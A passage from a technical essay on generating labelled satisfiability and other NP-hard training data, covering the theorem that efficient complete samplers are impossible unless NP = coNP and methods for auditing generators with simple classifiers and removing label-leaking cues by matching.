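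Serrano, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Satisfied*, wanted billions of labelled formulas with up to about a thousand variables, which ruled out labelling them with a solver. They built the infeasible ones by running resolution backwards. Resolution is a proof system with a single rule, which infers "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". A refutation ends when the rule produces the empty clause, which no assignment satisfies. Their generator starts from the empty clause and splits it into "x" and "not x". It then splits "x" into "x or y" and "x or not y", and keeps splitting randomly chosen clauses on randomly chosen variables. Finally, it adds random clauses until the formula has the desired size.

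The resulting contradictions vary far more than the eight-clause core, but they all have short resolution refutations. The generator in effect constructs a refutation of every infeasible formula it produces, and it spends too little time on each formula to construct a long one. It can therefore never produce a Tseitin formula on a large expander graph, which has no short resolution refutation.

Another program can write such a formula quickly, because a parity argument guarantees that the formula is infeasible. So each fast generator misses some infeasible formulas that another can produce. This raises the question of whether a single fast generator could produce them all.

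### Why no cheap generator covers every instance

Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020), in *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, proved that the answer is no if NP ≠ coNP, a standard assumption in complexity theory. Their argument needs two definitions:

- An efficient sampler is a program that uses random bits to produce instances with correct labels, in polynomial time. This means that its running time stays below some fixed power of the instance's size, such as its square or cube.
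- A sampler is complete if it can produce every instance of the problem, however small the probability.

A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every instance with the answer "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every instance with the answer "no" has one. Satisfiability is in NP because a solution is such a certificate. Nobody knows whether it is also in coNP. Some infeasible formulas have short refutations, but the general methods, such as listing every assignment, can produce exponentially long ones. If every infeasible formula had such a certificate, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most complexity theorists expect that they are not.

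The sampler's own random bits are a certificate. Suppose the sampler reads the bits r and outputs the instance x with the label "infeasible".

1. The string r is short, because a program that runs in polynomial time can read only polynomially many bits.
2. Anyone who has r can check the label by running the sampler on r and confirming that it outputs x with the label "infeasible".
3. The check can't mislead, because the sampler never produces a wrong label. If x were feasible, no string of bits would lead to x with the label "infeasible".
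4. The same reasoning applies to an instance with the label "feasible".

Both labels therefore have short certificates, so classifying the sampler's output is in both NP and coNP (written NP ∩ coNP). This holds even if nobody can work out r from x, because membership requires only that a certificate exists. Strictly speaking, this is a promise problem, meaning that the classifier has to be right only on inputs from a guaranteed set, here the instances the sampler can produce. *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography* covers such problems.

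Unless NP = coNP, no efficient sampler for an NP-hard problem, such as satisfiability, is complete. Suppose one were. Because the problem is NP-hard, any problem in NP can be converted to it quickly without changing the answers. An instance whose answer is "no" then becomes an infeasible instance, which the complete sampler can produce from some string of random bits. Those bits certify the "no", so every problem in NP is also in coNP. Exchanging "yes" and "no" gives the reverse, so NP = coNP.

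For satisfiability, the argument also implies that the missing instances are infeasible formulas, and that there are infinitely many of them. A generator that plants solutions can produce every feasible formula, since any such formula has a solution that the generator might have picked first. If an efficient sampler missed only finitely many infeasible formulas, a developer could add them to the program as a list, and it would then cover every infeasible formula, which the argument rules out.

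Tolerating occasional mistakes doesn't remove the obstacle. In *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances* (1999), Karg, Köbler and Schuler studied programs that generate certified test cases. They proved that Monte Carlo generators, which are randomised and may err, can exist only for problems in coAM. This class resembles coNP but allows randomised checks, and complexity theorists don't expect it to contain NP-hard problems either. They also showed that generators can make test instances for every search problem in NP if they may consult an oracle that solves NP problems. In practice, a solver serves as the oracle.

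The assumption NP ≠ coNP remains unproved. It implies P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. P ≠ NP was also unproved when Cook (2026) described the October results in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. The new algorithms for three-literal formulas still take more than polynomial time, so they do not affect the theorem. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof in November of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that researchers have considered a warm-up for it since the late 1970s.

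### A problem whose labels are in the first bit

The missing instances might not matter much if the others were representative. Yehuda and colleagues tried to show how unrepresentative the others can be, using an artificial problem for which every efficient sampler produces trivial data.

They begin with a set of strings, L1, that efficient programs almost never produce. To find it, they define a program P that picks one of the first g(n) programs in a list of all programs, where g grows slowly with the string length n, and runs it for slightly more than polynomial time. Once n is large enough, any given efficient program is among the first g(n), and P picks it with probability 1/g(n). The efficient program therefore can't produce strings from any set more than g(n) times as often as P does. An earlier theorem about sampling implies that for infinitely many lengths there is a set of strings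 that P produces with only a tiny probability ε(n), but that a slower program produces nearly always. L1 is the union of these sets. An efficient program therefore produces a string in L1 with probability at most g(n)ε(n), and g grows slowly enough that this product tends to zero.

An instance of the artificial problem is a single bit followed by a string. The bit gives the label unless the string belongs to L1. A classifier that reads only the bit is right on nearly all the large instances that any efficient sampler produces, but it fails on the strings in L1, which account for all of the problem's difficulty.

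Yehuda and colleagues state that L1 is NP-hard, but their published proof shows only that efficient programs avoid it. The statement may also be wrong. If L1 were NP-hard, a fast conversion would turn every feasible formula into a member of L1. A program could then choose a solution, write a formula it satisfies and convert that formula, which would seem to produce a member of L1 every time. The example still illustrates how a cue can label everything a sampler produces but be useless elsewhere, though it doesn't show that this happens for an NP-hard problem. The theorem about complete samplers doesn't depend on this example.

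### The query-containment experiment

Yehuda and colleagues also trained a neural network on a real NP-hard problem from database theory, deciding whether one query is contained in another. Query p is contained in query q if every result of p is also a result of q on every database. For example, "people who follow someone who follows them back" is contained in "people who follow someone". The queries in the experiment join several conditions with "and".

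A solver labelled a set of query pairs, and a program then made 99 variants of each pair through rewrites that preserve the label, so each solver call yielded 100 training examples. If p is contained in q, it remains so when p becomes stricter or q becomes looser. The program could therefore add a condition to p, merge two of p's variables, delete a condition from q, or split one of q's variables. If p is not contained in q, the program could add a condition to q, merge two of q's variables, or split one of p's. For either label, it could also shuffle the conditions.

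The network reached 94.2% accuracy on a fresh test set from the same procedure. Its accuracy was much lower on two other test sets, whose pairs the solver had labelled individually, even though always answering "not contained" would have scored more than 90% on one of them.

The drop fits the idea that easily generated data covers only an easy part of the problem, and the rewrites suggest a more specific explanation. Yehuda and colleagues had designed a distribution of random query pairs in which one process makes both classes and about half the pairs are contained. They expected that "syntactic features alone are unlikely to help classification" on such pairs. The rewrites introduce syntactic differences between the classes. In contained pairs, p can only gain conditions and q can only lose them. In the other pairs, only q can gain conditions, and neither query loses any. Also, p loses variables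 and q gains them in contained pairs, while the reverse happens in the other pairs.

If the original pairs all have the same size, adding or deleting a single condition reveals the label. A network could use the condition counts without comparing the queries, but pairs that were never rewritten would lack this cue. A classifier that sees only the counts would show how much of the 94.2% they explain.

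The theorem can't explain the drop, because it is about what happens as instances grow, and the queries in this experiment were small enough for a solver to label.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem limits the programs that make labelled data, not what a model can learn from data labelled by a solver or how well a model generalises from incomplete data. Later papers have sometimes overstated it. For example, *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation* (2025) cites it as a provably negative result for machine learning on NP-hard problems.

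The theorem doesn't limit the generator at any fixed size. A developer who trains on formulas with 100 variables can draw them at random and label each with a solver, so any formula of that size can occur. The theorem starts to matter when the instances are too large for a solver.

Completeness is also a poor measure of a dataset's quality. A complete sampler might produce the interesting instances only once in a trillion runs, while the only instances an incomplete sampler misses might be ones that never arise in practice. The planted-solution generator can produce every feasible formula, yet a model can classify its output by counting signs.

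The missing instances would be useless to some developers. If a model must support the verdict "impossible" with a machine-checkable refutation, it can earn the reward for that verdict only on instances with refutations short enough to write down. An efficient sampler can, in principle, produce all of these. It guesses an instance and a refutation at random, outputs the instance as infeasible if the refutation is valid, and otherwise outputs a standard feasible instance. Nearly every guess would fail, so the sampler is impractical, but it shows that the theorem doesn't rule out any instance these developers need.

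Yehuda and colleagues exempt methods that learn without labels, such as reinforcement learning. This exemption covers feasible instances, because a program can check a proposed solution without knowing the label in advance. But a program needs the label to grade an answer that only states that no solution exists, so the exemption doesn't cover rewards for such answers.

The theorem also doesn't imply that a generator's output contains a readable cue. A task in NP ∩ coNP isn't NP-hard unless NP = coNP, but it can still be far too hard for any practical program. Cryptography depends on people being able to create hard problems whose answers they already know. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) credits Impagliazzo with observing that such problems exist if and only if one-way functions do, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse.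 Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but the survey *Average-Case Complexity* notes that many cryptographic tasks are possible only if they do.

A standard construction from cryptography shows how a generator could use little compute and leave no readable cues. It uses a one-way permutation f, a one-way function that rearranges the strings of each length so that each output comes from exactly one input.

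1. Pick a random string x and compute y = f(x).
2. Pick a random set of positions in the string.
3. Ask whether there is a string that f turns into y and that has an odd number of ones at those positions.

f maps only x to y, so the generator computes the label by counting ones in x. About half the instances are feasible, both classes have the same form, and x is a short certificate for either label. Goldreich and Levin proved in 1989 that any fast method of predicting this label noticeably better than chance would yield a fast method of inverting f. So if one-way permutations exist, this generator leaves no cue that a fast program could use.

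It would make poor training data for the same reason. At sizes where f is hard to reverse, a model could not learn to beat chance either. At sizes small enough for a model to search through the possible strings, a solver can label ordinary instances just as well.

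## Auditing the data with classifiers that cannot reason

Before training a model, a developer can check whether a particular generator leaves readable cues, which complexity theory doesn't settle. The developer trains a simple classifier that cannot search for a solution to predict the labels. If the classifier beats chance on fresh instances, some easily computed property of the instances predicts the label.

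*The Geometry of Logic* (2026) uses 2,000 random formulas with 20 variables from SATLIB, a public library of test problems for solvers. All 1,000 feasible formulas have 91 clauses and all 1,000 infeasible ones have 110, so the clause count alone gives the label. The experiment's task was instead to decide whether a given assignment satisfies a formula, but the cue carried over into the main test set, where every satisfying assignment belongs to a 91-clause formula and every failing one to a 110-clause formula. The network could not have learned this pattern because it trained only on 91-clause formulas, with both satisfying and failing assignments, but a model trained on data like the test set could have.

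### The procedure

The audit is a loop:

1. Generate several thousand instances with the complete pipeline, half of them feasible, and compute features from the exact text that the model will read.
2. Train two classifiers on these features. One is linear, such as logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds them up. The other is an ensemble of decision trees, such as a random forest, in which each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the features and the trees then vote.
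3. Measure the accuracy of both on fresh instances.
4. Rank the features by their contribution and trace the top ones back to a construction step.
5. Repair that step, generate new data and start again.

None of the features should require a search for a solution. The table lists features that would expose the cues described earlier.

| Feature | Construction step it can expose |
|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses, their ratio, last digit of the clause count | Adding or deleting a clause, sampling the labels at different densities |
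| Difference between the counts in the header and in the formula itself | Merging two variables |
| Fewest and most appearances of any variable, or edges at any vertex | Isolated contradictions, dead ends |
| Largest number of clauses on the same variables | Planting a core |
| Average squared difference between a variable's positive and negative appearances | Planting a solution |
| Each constant, and its distance from the others | Changing a number |
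| Frequency of each token and each pair of neighbouring tokens | Rewriting by a language model |
| Contents of the first and last clause, breaks in the sorting order | Appending a clause |
| Text length | Any addition |

The list includes extremes as well as averages because averages can miss a local mark, such as the core that Gal and colleagues plant. The position of an edit usually isn't visible in the text, but the generator can log it, and the developer can check whether the edits cluster in one part of the instance.

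A linear model needs little data and its weights are easy to read, but it misses some combinations of features that a tree can use. In the earlier example, where neither the variable count nor the clause count reveals the label but their ratio does, logistic regression gives both counts a weight of zero and can only guess. A tree that splits on one count and then the other classifies every formula correctly. The linear model does too if the ratio is added as a third feature, which is a reason to include ratios even though they can be computed from the counts.

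A classifier's accuracy depends partly on how instances are split between the training and test sets. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) audited benchmarks of questions about images and videos with classifiers that had no access to the images or videos. On one benchmark, VSI-Bench, a random forest scored 43.0% with a random split, but 38.8% when all questions about the same scene were kept in the same set. Part of the first score therefore came from recognising scenes. The equivalent of a scene here is an original instance from which the generator makes several variants. If the variants share a label, dividing them between the training and test sets inflates the accuracy. If the generator makes an infeasible instance by editing a feasible one and the two are put in different sets, the training instance most similar to the test instance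 has the opposite label. This can push accuracy below 50% and hide a leak.

Some useful features, such as how often a constant occurs in infeasible instances, depend on labels, so the developer must compute them from the training instances alone. Brown and colleagues suggest checking this by shuffling the test instances' labels and confirming that no feature value changes.

### Telling a leak from chance

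Suppose the better classifier is right on 56% of 2,000 fresh instances, half of them feasible. If the features carried no information, every prediction would amount to a coin toss, and the standard error of the accuracy would be

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 2,000) ≈ 0.011,

or 1.1 percentage points. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, use this reasoning as a general test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The observed accuracy is more than five standard errors above 50%, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million audits. The leak is real. Since the best possible accuracy is ½ + TV/2, the total variation distance between the two classes' features is at least about 0.12.

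Small leaks are harder to detect. When a generator adds one clause to formulas with 180 to 220 clauses, the best accuracy from size alone is 51.2%, as calculated earlier. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula for the power of the test, an audit with 2,000 test instances and a 5% significance level would detect this leak only 29% of the time, even with the best possible classifier. Detecting it 90% of the time takes about 14,400 test instances, which a generator can easily supply if it produces each one in milliseconds.

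The test set should contain equal numbers of both labels even if the training data will not. With 10% infeasible instances, a classifier that always answers "feasible" is right 90% of the time without using any feature. Balanced accuracy corrects for this, but it is less precise on an uneven split. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) models the errors in each class separately. Under that approach, the standard error can reach 1.9 points for 1,800 feasible and 200 infeasible instances, compared with 1.1 for an even split. A developer who runs 20 audits of clean data at the 5% level should also expect one to falsely indicate a leak, so any surprising result is worth retesting on new instances.

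### What size of leak matters

A classifier can reach 56% accuracy on very different datasets. A weak cue might shift the odds slightly on every instance, so that half the instances are infeasible with probability 0.44 and the other half with probability 0.56. Or a strong cue might determine the label of 12% of the instances and be absent from the rest, where guessing is right half the time.

Under the incentive formula of Peng and colleagues, with the earlier solving rate of 10% and penalty of 0.5, attempting a problem has a higher expected reward than calling it impossible only if the chance that it is infeasible is below 0.375. The weak cue never brings the chance that low, so it adds nothing to the average reward of 0.25 for calling everything impossible. With the strong cue, a model can identify the 6% of instances that are certain to be feasible and attempt those, which raises the average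 to 0.286.

If the model solves half of the feasible problems, the limit is 0.5, and even the weak cue determines every decision. Either cue then raises the average reward from 0.25 to 0.31. A leak can therefore be useless to a model early in training but raise its reward as it improves, so a developer can't dismiss a leak just because the current model gains nothing from it. The classifier's predicted probabilities show which kind of cue is present. A few instances with predictions near 0 or 1 suggest a strong local mark, which the developer can find by reading those instances.

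### Judging each stratum separately

A stratum is a group of instances with something in common, such as a generator family, a size or a difficulty level. If one of ten equally large families leaks its labels completely and the others leak nothing, the pooled accuracy is 55%. That looks like a mild problem across the whole dataset, even though the model can take a perfect shortcut on a tenth of it. Opposite cues can also cancel in a linear model, for example if infeasible formulas are denser in one family and sparser in another.

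*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines benchmarks for identifying which step of an AI agent's run caused a failure. One of them, AFTraj, mixes errors that its developers injected with errors that agents made on their own. A classifier that read one step at a time, and so could not compare steps, found 65.7% of the injected errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. This difference is not visible in its overall accuracy of 50.3%, which matched GPT-4.1's.

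Injection may not explain the whole gap, because every coding failure in the test set was injected and most of the agentic ones were natural. Among agentic failures alone, the gap shrank from 45.7 to 12.5 points, and the sample was so small that chance could explain the remaining gap. Strata should therefore differ in only one respect where the data allow it, and each needs its own test set that is large enough. With 200 instances, the standard error is 3.5 points, so only large leaks would be detectable.

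### How well standard features predict the label

Provan-Bessell, Dalla and colleagues (2022) present *SATfeatPy*, a Python library that computes up to 327 features of a logical formula. They tested it on 3,000 formulas, half of them feasible, from ten problem categories. The formulas came from CNFgen, a program that writes standard types such as pigeonhole and graph-colouring problems. A random forest and XGBoost, another kind of tree ensemble, predicted each formula's label (feasible or infeasible) and its category. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, over ten rounds of tenfold cross-validation, which tests each formula with a classifier trained on others.

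| Feature set | Features | Label, random forest | Label, XGBoost | Category, random forest | Seconds per formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SATzilla, static | 38 | 91.33 | 90.68 | 99.65 | 0.03 |
| SATzilla with probing | 69 | 99.45 | 99.54 | 99.59 | 3.18 |
| ANT | 4 | 85.94 | 81.82 | 93.14 | 0.15 |
| ALF | 254 | 91.65 | 93.85 | 99.79 | 119.54 |
| All | 327 | 98.93 | 99.54 | 99.83 | 122.89 |

The static SATzilla features describe the formula as written, including its size, density, balance of signs, and how often variables and clauses connect. The 31 probing features come from running solvers briefly, and include the number of deductions a solver makes at various search depths and the number of clauses that local search leaves unsatisfied. Probing cuts the random forest's error from 8.7% to 0.6%, but it also partly solves the formula, since a solver that soon runs into contradictions everywhere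 has nearly proved the formula unsatisfiable.

An audit should therefore start with static features alone, because only they show that a model could predict the label from the text alone. A second run with probing features measures whether the two classes differ in difficulty, which can itself be a cue.

The two kinds of feature are easy to mix by accident. The original SATzilla simplifies each formula before it computes even the static features. Sometimes this simplification solves the formula or proves it infeasible, and SATzilla then outputs no features, so a missing value could reveal the label. Computing the features from the original text is safer for an audit.

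An accuracy of 91% from 38 static features is high, but the pooled figure doesn't show whether the features reveal the label in all ten categories or only a few. The same features identify the category almost perfectly in a few hundredths of a second, so a classifier can use any difference in label ratio between categories as a cue. Suppose a dataset had equal numbers of pigeonhole and colouring formulas, and 80% of the pigeonhole formulas but 20% of the colouring formulas were infeasible. A classifier that recognised only the category could then get 80% of the labels right. To remove this cue, the ratio of feasible to infeasible problems has to be the same in every category.

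Provan-Bessell and colleagues also ranked the features, using a random forest with 10,000 trees. The ten most important for predicting the label all belong to the ALF set, and five of them describe the graph that links each clause to its variables. The top feature is the most common edge weight in the part of this graph that covers negative literals. Yet the ALF set predicts the label much less well than SATzilla with probing, and adding it to the SATzilla features does not help. When many features carry the same information, importance is split among them more or less arbitrarily, so the scores are unreliable. To confirm that a feature matters, the developer can remove it along with closely related features, retrain and see whether accuracy falls.

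A newer extractor may work better for large formulas. Shavit and Hoos (2024), in *Revisiting SATZilla Features in 2024*, updated the SATzilla code to handle such formulas and improved accuracy by up to 3% when predicting the labels of recent competition problems.

### Prediction without a construction cue

Accuracy above 50% doesn't always come from the way a generator builds its instances. In *Predicting Satisfiability at the Phase Transition*, Xu, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2012) studied random formulas with three literals per clause, all generated by the same process and labelled by a solver. They generated 1,000 formulas at each of 21 sizes from 100 to 600 variables. Each formula with v variables had 4.258v + 58.26v^(−2/3) clauses, rounded to a whole number, which makes about half the formulas feasible at every size. All formulas of a given size therefore had the same clause count and density.

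The researchers left out probing features. Their earlier study had reached 86% accuracy on formulas with 400 variables, but some of its features could solve small formulas outright, which inflates the accuracy. A forest of 99 trees, using 61 features that cannot solve a formula, reached 72% on formulas of that size. Across all sizes, the median accuracy ranged from 68% to 76% and did not appear to decline as formulas grew. A forest trained only on formulas with 100 variables did about as well on larger ones, even those with 600 variables, which took the solver a median of ten hours.

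Two features provided most of this accuracy. One measures how evenly positive and negative appearances balance for each variable. The other comes from a relaxed version of the problem in which a variable can take any value between 0 and 1. A standard optimisation method finds the values that satisfy the clauses by the largest total margin, and the feature measures how much the variables differ in their distance from the nearest whole number. Xu and colleagues reduced these to a rule with three cases:

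- If the distances vary more than average, predict "feasible". This was right 60% to 70% of the time.
- If they vary less and the signs are balanced, predict "infeasible". This was right 70% to 80% of the time.
- If they vary less and the signs are unbalanced, predict "feasible". This was right about half the time.

The whole rule was right more than 65% of the time at every size. The sign feature makes sense because a variable that appears mostly with one sign can take the value that satisfies most of its clauses, which leaves fewer clauses to conflict. But this is only a tendency, and a model that relied on it would mislabel many formulas.

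Surface features also predict the answers to simpler logic problems. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) generated problems that ask whether a statement follows from a list of facts and rules. Extra rules can only make more statements provable, so the answer was "yes" in about half of the problems with 38 rules but in 93% of those with 80. Combinations of features predicted the answer even better. The answer was "yes" in 90.8% of problems with 15 facts. Among those problems, restricting the average rule length to a narrow range raised the share to 97.5%, and fixing the number of rules at 58 raised it to 99.1%. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that nobody could list all such features.

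So 50% is the wrong baseline for some kinds of problem. The developer can run the same classifiers on a solver-labelled reference set of the same size and density and compare the scores. At the speed Gal and colleagues measured, labelling 1,000 pairs of 250-variable formulas would take a little over an hour. If the classifiers score 85% on the constructed data and 70% on the reference set, the construction probably added cues. Equal scores don't rule out added cues, because a generator can weaken a natural cue while adding an artificial one, so the feature rankings for the two sets should also agree.

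### Hiding part of the instance

Hand-written features cover only the cues that someone thought of. A partial-input audit doesn't require a list of cues. It gives a text classifier a part of the instance that is too small to determine the answer, and checks whether the classifier can still predict the label.

The method became well known through natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. For the SNLI dataset, crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67% of the test set, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common answer. This worked because the workers often wrote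 contradictions with words like "nobody" and "no", and their neutral sentences tended to be long.

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues measured how strongly each word was associated with each answer, after adding 100 to every count. Without such a correction, some rare words look like perfect predictors by chance. In a balanced dataset, about 1 in 32 tokens that appear in just five instances would appear only in infeasible ones.

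Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets and did better than always guessing the most common answer on six. The relative gains were largest where people had been asked to write the hypotheses. On one dataset that a program had converted from another task, the classifier reached 86.6% without the premise, while the best published system given both sentences reached 80.6%.

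Sentences written by language models also contain cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment with models in place of the crowd workers, and classifiers again did well without the premise. A classifier trained on one model's sentences also worked better on other models' sentences than on human ones, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns. Developers who have a language model write contradictions into mathematics problems, as Peng and colleagues did, would therefore probably not remove the cues by switching to another model.

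An infeasible problem has no separate premise to hide, so the developer has to give the classifier a part of the problem that cannot show whether the whole is feasible. In a satisfiability problem, the part could be a single clause. Each clause has a solution on its own, so a classifier that scores clauses one at a time cannot detect a contradiction between them. In a mathematics problem, the part could be a single sentence. Xu and Gao tested single steps in this way, using agent runs from another benchmark, Who&When Pro, whose developers had injected one error into each run. A logistic regression that scored each step separately, using only word frequencies, picked out the faulty step in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs of another. Deleting conspicuous recurring phrases such as "repetitive loop" from the first system's runs lowered the accuracy only to 98.4%. The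 classifier relied most on common words like "already", "so" and "now", which a developer would not think to put on a list of suspicious features.

A language model can serve as a stronger classifier if it has to answer immediately. Its score reflects both what it already knew and what it learned from the dataset, so Brown and colleagues compared its accuracy before and after training on part of the data. On VSI-Bench, whose questions follow templates, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 42.7% for a model that never saw the videos. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions, accuracy stayed near 34%. The audit of 5,130 VSI-Bench questions took 36 minutes on one graphics processor.

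High accuracy on partial input is strong evidence of a cue, but low accuracy is only weak evidence that the data has none. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding one code word to the premise and one to the hypothesis. Each word occurred equally often with all three answers, but the pair determined the answer. A classifier that saw only one sentence learned nothing from the code, but one that saw both could be right every time.

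They found a milder case in SNLI itself. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise, which looks useless to a human reader, raised the score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples that the first classifier had failed on.

A generator that merges two variables and leaves the header unchanged could produce such a split cue by accident. If the formulas vary in size and the generator renumbers the remaining variables, a mismatch between the header and the clauses reveals the label, even though the header alone carries no information about it and the clauses alone carry very little. An audit should therefore also include features that compare parts of the instance, and at least one classifier that reads the whole text.

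### What a fail and a pass justify

A failed audit, in which a classifier clearly beats the reference score, justifies repairing the generator before training. It shows that a cue exists, but not that a given model uses it. In Xu and Gao's agent runs, the words of a single step were enough to find every error in the first system, yet GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3, which had not trained on the benchmark's labels, found only 56% to 59% of those errors. A model that earns rewards on such data is more likely to learn the cue, but only tests on the trained model can show whether it did.

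The conclusion also depends on the classifier being too weak to solve the problem. Zhang, Li and colleagues proved that BERT, a small language model often used as a text classifier, can in principle solve their logic problems exactly if the number of deduction steps is at least two less than its number of layers. Such a network could therefore succeed by real deduction. A linear model trained on clause counts could not, but it also misses far more surface cues.

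A dataset that passes may still contain cues that the developer's chosen features and classifiers missed. Xu and colleagues' forest reached 73% on threshold formulas with 600 variables. In *Predicting Propositional Satisfiability via End-to-End Learning* (2020), Cameron, Chen and colleagues trained neural networks directly on the formulas and reached 84% at the same size, so the formulas contained predictive information that the 61 features had not captured. Feng and colleagues describe a similar case with SWAG, a multiple-choice dataset whose makers had chosen the incorrect options to fool a set of simple classifiers. BERT, a stronger model that was given the full input, solved it easily.

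The size of the test set also limits what a passed audit shows. An accuracy of 50.5% on 2,000 instances is compatible with a true accuracy of almost 53%. A useful record of a passed audit therefore lists the features, the classifiers, the number of test instances and the result for each stratum, so that someone who later suspects another cue can check whether the audit would have detected it.

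## Matching the statistics of feasible and infeasible instances

When an audit finds a cue, the developer can often remove it by matching, which means making the feature behind it equally common among feasible and infeasible instances. A rule that uses this feature alone is then right only half the time. The full procedure has six steps:

1. Use the same sizes and densities for both labels.
2. If the generator edits some instances to make them infeasible, apply similar but harmless edits to the feasible ones.
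3. Sort the instances into bins by the features that the audit found, and keep equal numbers of both labels in each bin.
4. Do the same for the effort that each instance takes to solve.
5. Shuffle the clauses and rename the variables.
6. Repeat the audit, because any of these steps can add a new cue.

### Equal size and density

Drawing both labels from one random process at the same density works only where both labels are common. A solver must check three formulas on average to find one of each label when half of all formulas are feasible, but about 100 when 99% are. Sampling near the threshold therefore balances the labels with few draws. The clause counts that Xu and colleagues used for random three-literal formulas give a roughly even split at every size they tested.

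For other kinds of problem, the developer has to find the threshold by experiment. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) did this in *Natural Language Satisfiability* for the problem of deciding whether a set of English sentences, such as "Every carpenter admires some writer", can all be true together. They varied the ratio of sentences to nouns and, where the sentences had transitive verbs, the ratio of sentences to verbs. At each setting, they generated random sets and measured what share were satisfiable. They drew their data only from settings where this share was between 35% and 65%, and labelled each instance with the theorem prover Z3.

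Even inside this region, the ratios slightly predict the label. At a setting where 65% of the sets are satisfiable, always answering "satisfiable" is right 65% of the time. If the settings were spread evenly between 35% and 65% satisfiable, the best guess from the ratios alone would be right 57.5% of the time. Balancing the labels across the whole dataset doesn't fix this, because they have to balance at each setting. Madusanka and colleagues also concede that some instances from the region are probably still trivial to solve.

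### Bins, weights and rejection

Suppose a generator has made 10,000 formulas with each label, and their densities follow the invented figures from the first section. In each density bin, the developer keeps all the formulas with the rarer label and an equal number with the other label.

| Density | Feasible | Infeasible | Kept of each label | Kept of each label if the overall spread must not change |
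|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 4.0 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4.0 to 4.5 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1,333 |
| above 4.5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 3,333 |

Simple binning discards 40% of the data and raises the middle bin's share of the remaining formulas from 40% to two thirds. Keeping the original spread of densities means discarding two thirds of the data. The bins also have to be narrow. If the infeasible formulas in the middle bin are mostly near 4.5 and the feasible ones mostly near 4.0, density still predicts the label within that bin.

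The 40% loss equals the total variation (TV) distance of 0.40. On balanced data, simple binning always keeps a share of 1 − TV, because it keeps the overlap of the two distributions. An audit can therefore estimate the loss before matching. If a classifier reaches accuracy a, TV is at least 2a − 1, so matching on all of its features together discards at least that share of the data. An accuracy of 56% means a loss of at least 12%. At the 91% that Provan-Bessell and colleagues reached with static features, the loss would be at least 82%.

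Reweighting keeps every instance but changes how much each one counts in training. To give the feasible formulas in the example the overall spread of 30%, 40% and 30%, the developer weights them by 0.6, 1 and 3 in the three bins. By the usual estimate, the 10,000 weighted formulas have an effective sample size of about 6,760, compared with the 3,333 formulas that remain after discarding. However, the 1,000 feasible formulas in the densest bin carry 30% of the weight, which makes them easier to memorise.

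With a generator, the developer can also replace whatever the matching discards. Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, did this by rejection. Their method spreads a chosen feature, which they call a salient variable, evenly over its possible values. It draws an instance, computes the feature's value x, and keeps the instance with probability

g(x) = (p_min + ε) / (p(x) + ε),

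where p(x) is the share of earlier draws with the value x and p_min is the share of the rarest value. With ε = 0, the result is uniform, but a very rare value makes the method slow. A larger ε speeds it up and leaves the distribution less even.

A developer can run Shin and colleagues' method separately on the feasible and the infeasible instances, so that both end up close to the same uniform distribution. They did not use it to match two labels themselves. With ε = 0.025, the value they used in one experiment, the method keeps the feasible formulas in the density example with probabilities of 24%, 29% and 100%. The best accuracy a classifier can get from density alone then falls from 70% to about 53%.

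Shin and colleagues ran their main experiment in Karel, a teaching language in which a program steers a robot around a grid. A network received five pairs of grids and had to write a program that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. After training on the standard data, it solved 73.5% of the usual test problems. When Shin and colleagues kept the test programs but drew new grids in which features such as the share of cells with walls were evenly spread, it solved 27.9%. On a narrower test set with many markers, it solved 0.04%, while a network trained on grids with evenly spread features solved 69.0%.

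The gain was less clear on 36 problems that people had written for teaching. The retrained network solved seven and the original four, but when the number of example grids varied during training, the retrained network solved 11 and the original 12. Many of these problems resembled the original data in the features that Shin and colleagues had equalised, so the original network was at less of a disadvantage.

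Their study also shows how easy it is to miss a feature. The network solved 99% of the standard test programs that contained only actions, with no loops or conditions, but only 16% of new programs consisting of a single action, which should be the easiest. Every program in the standard data had at least two actions, including at least one move. Shin and colleagues say that having to choose features by hand is a core limitation of their method.

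### Decoy edits and shuffling

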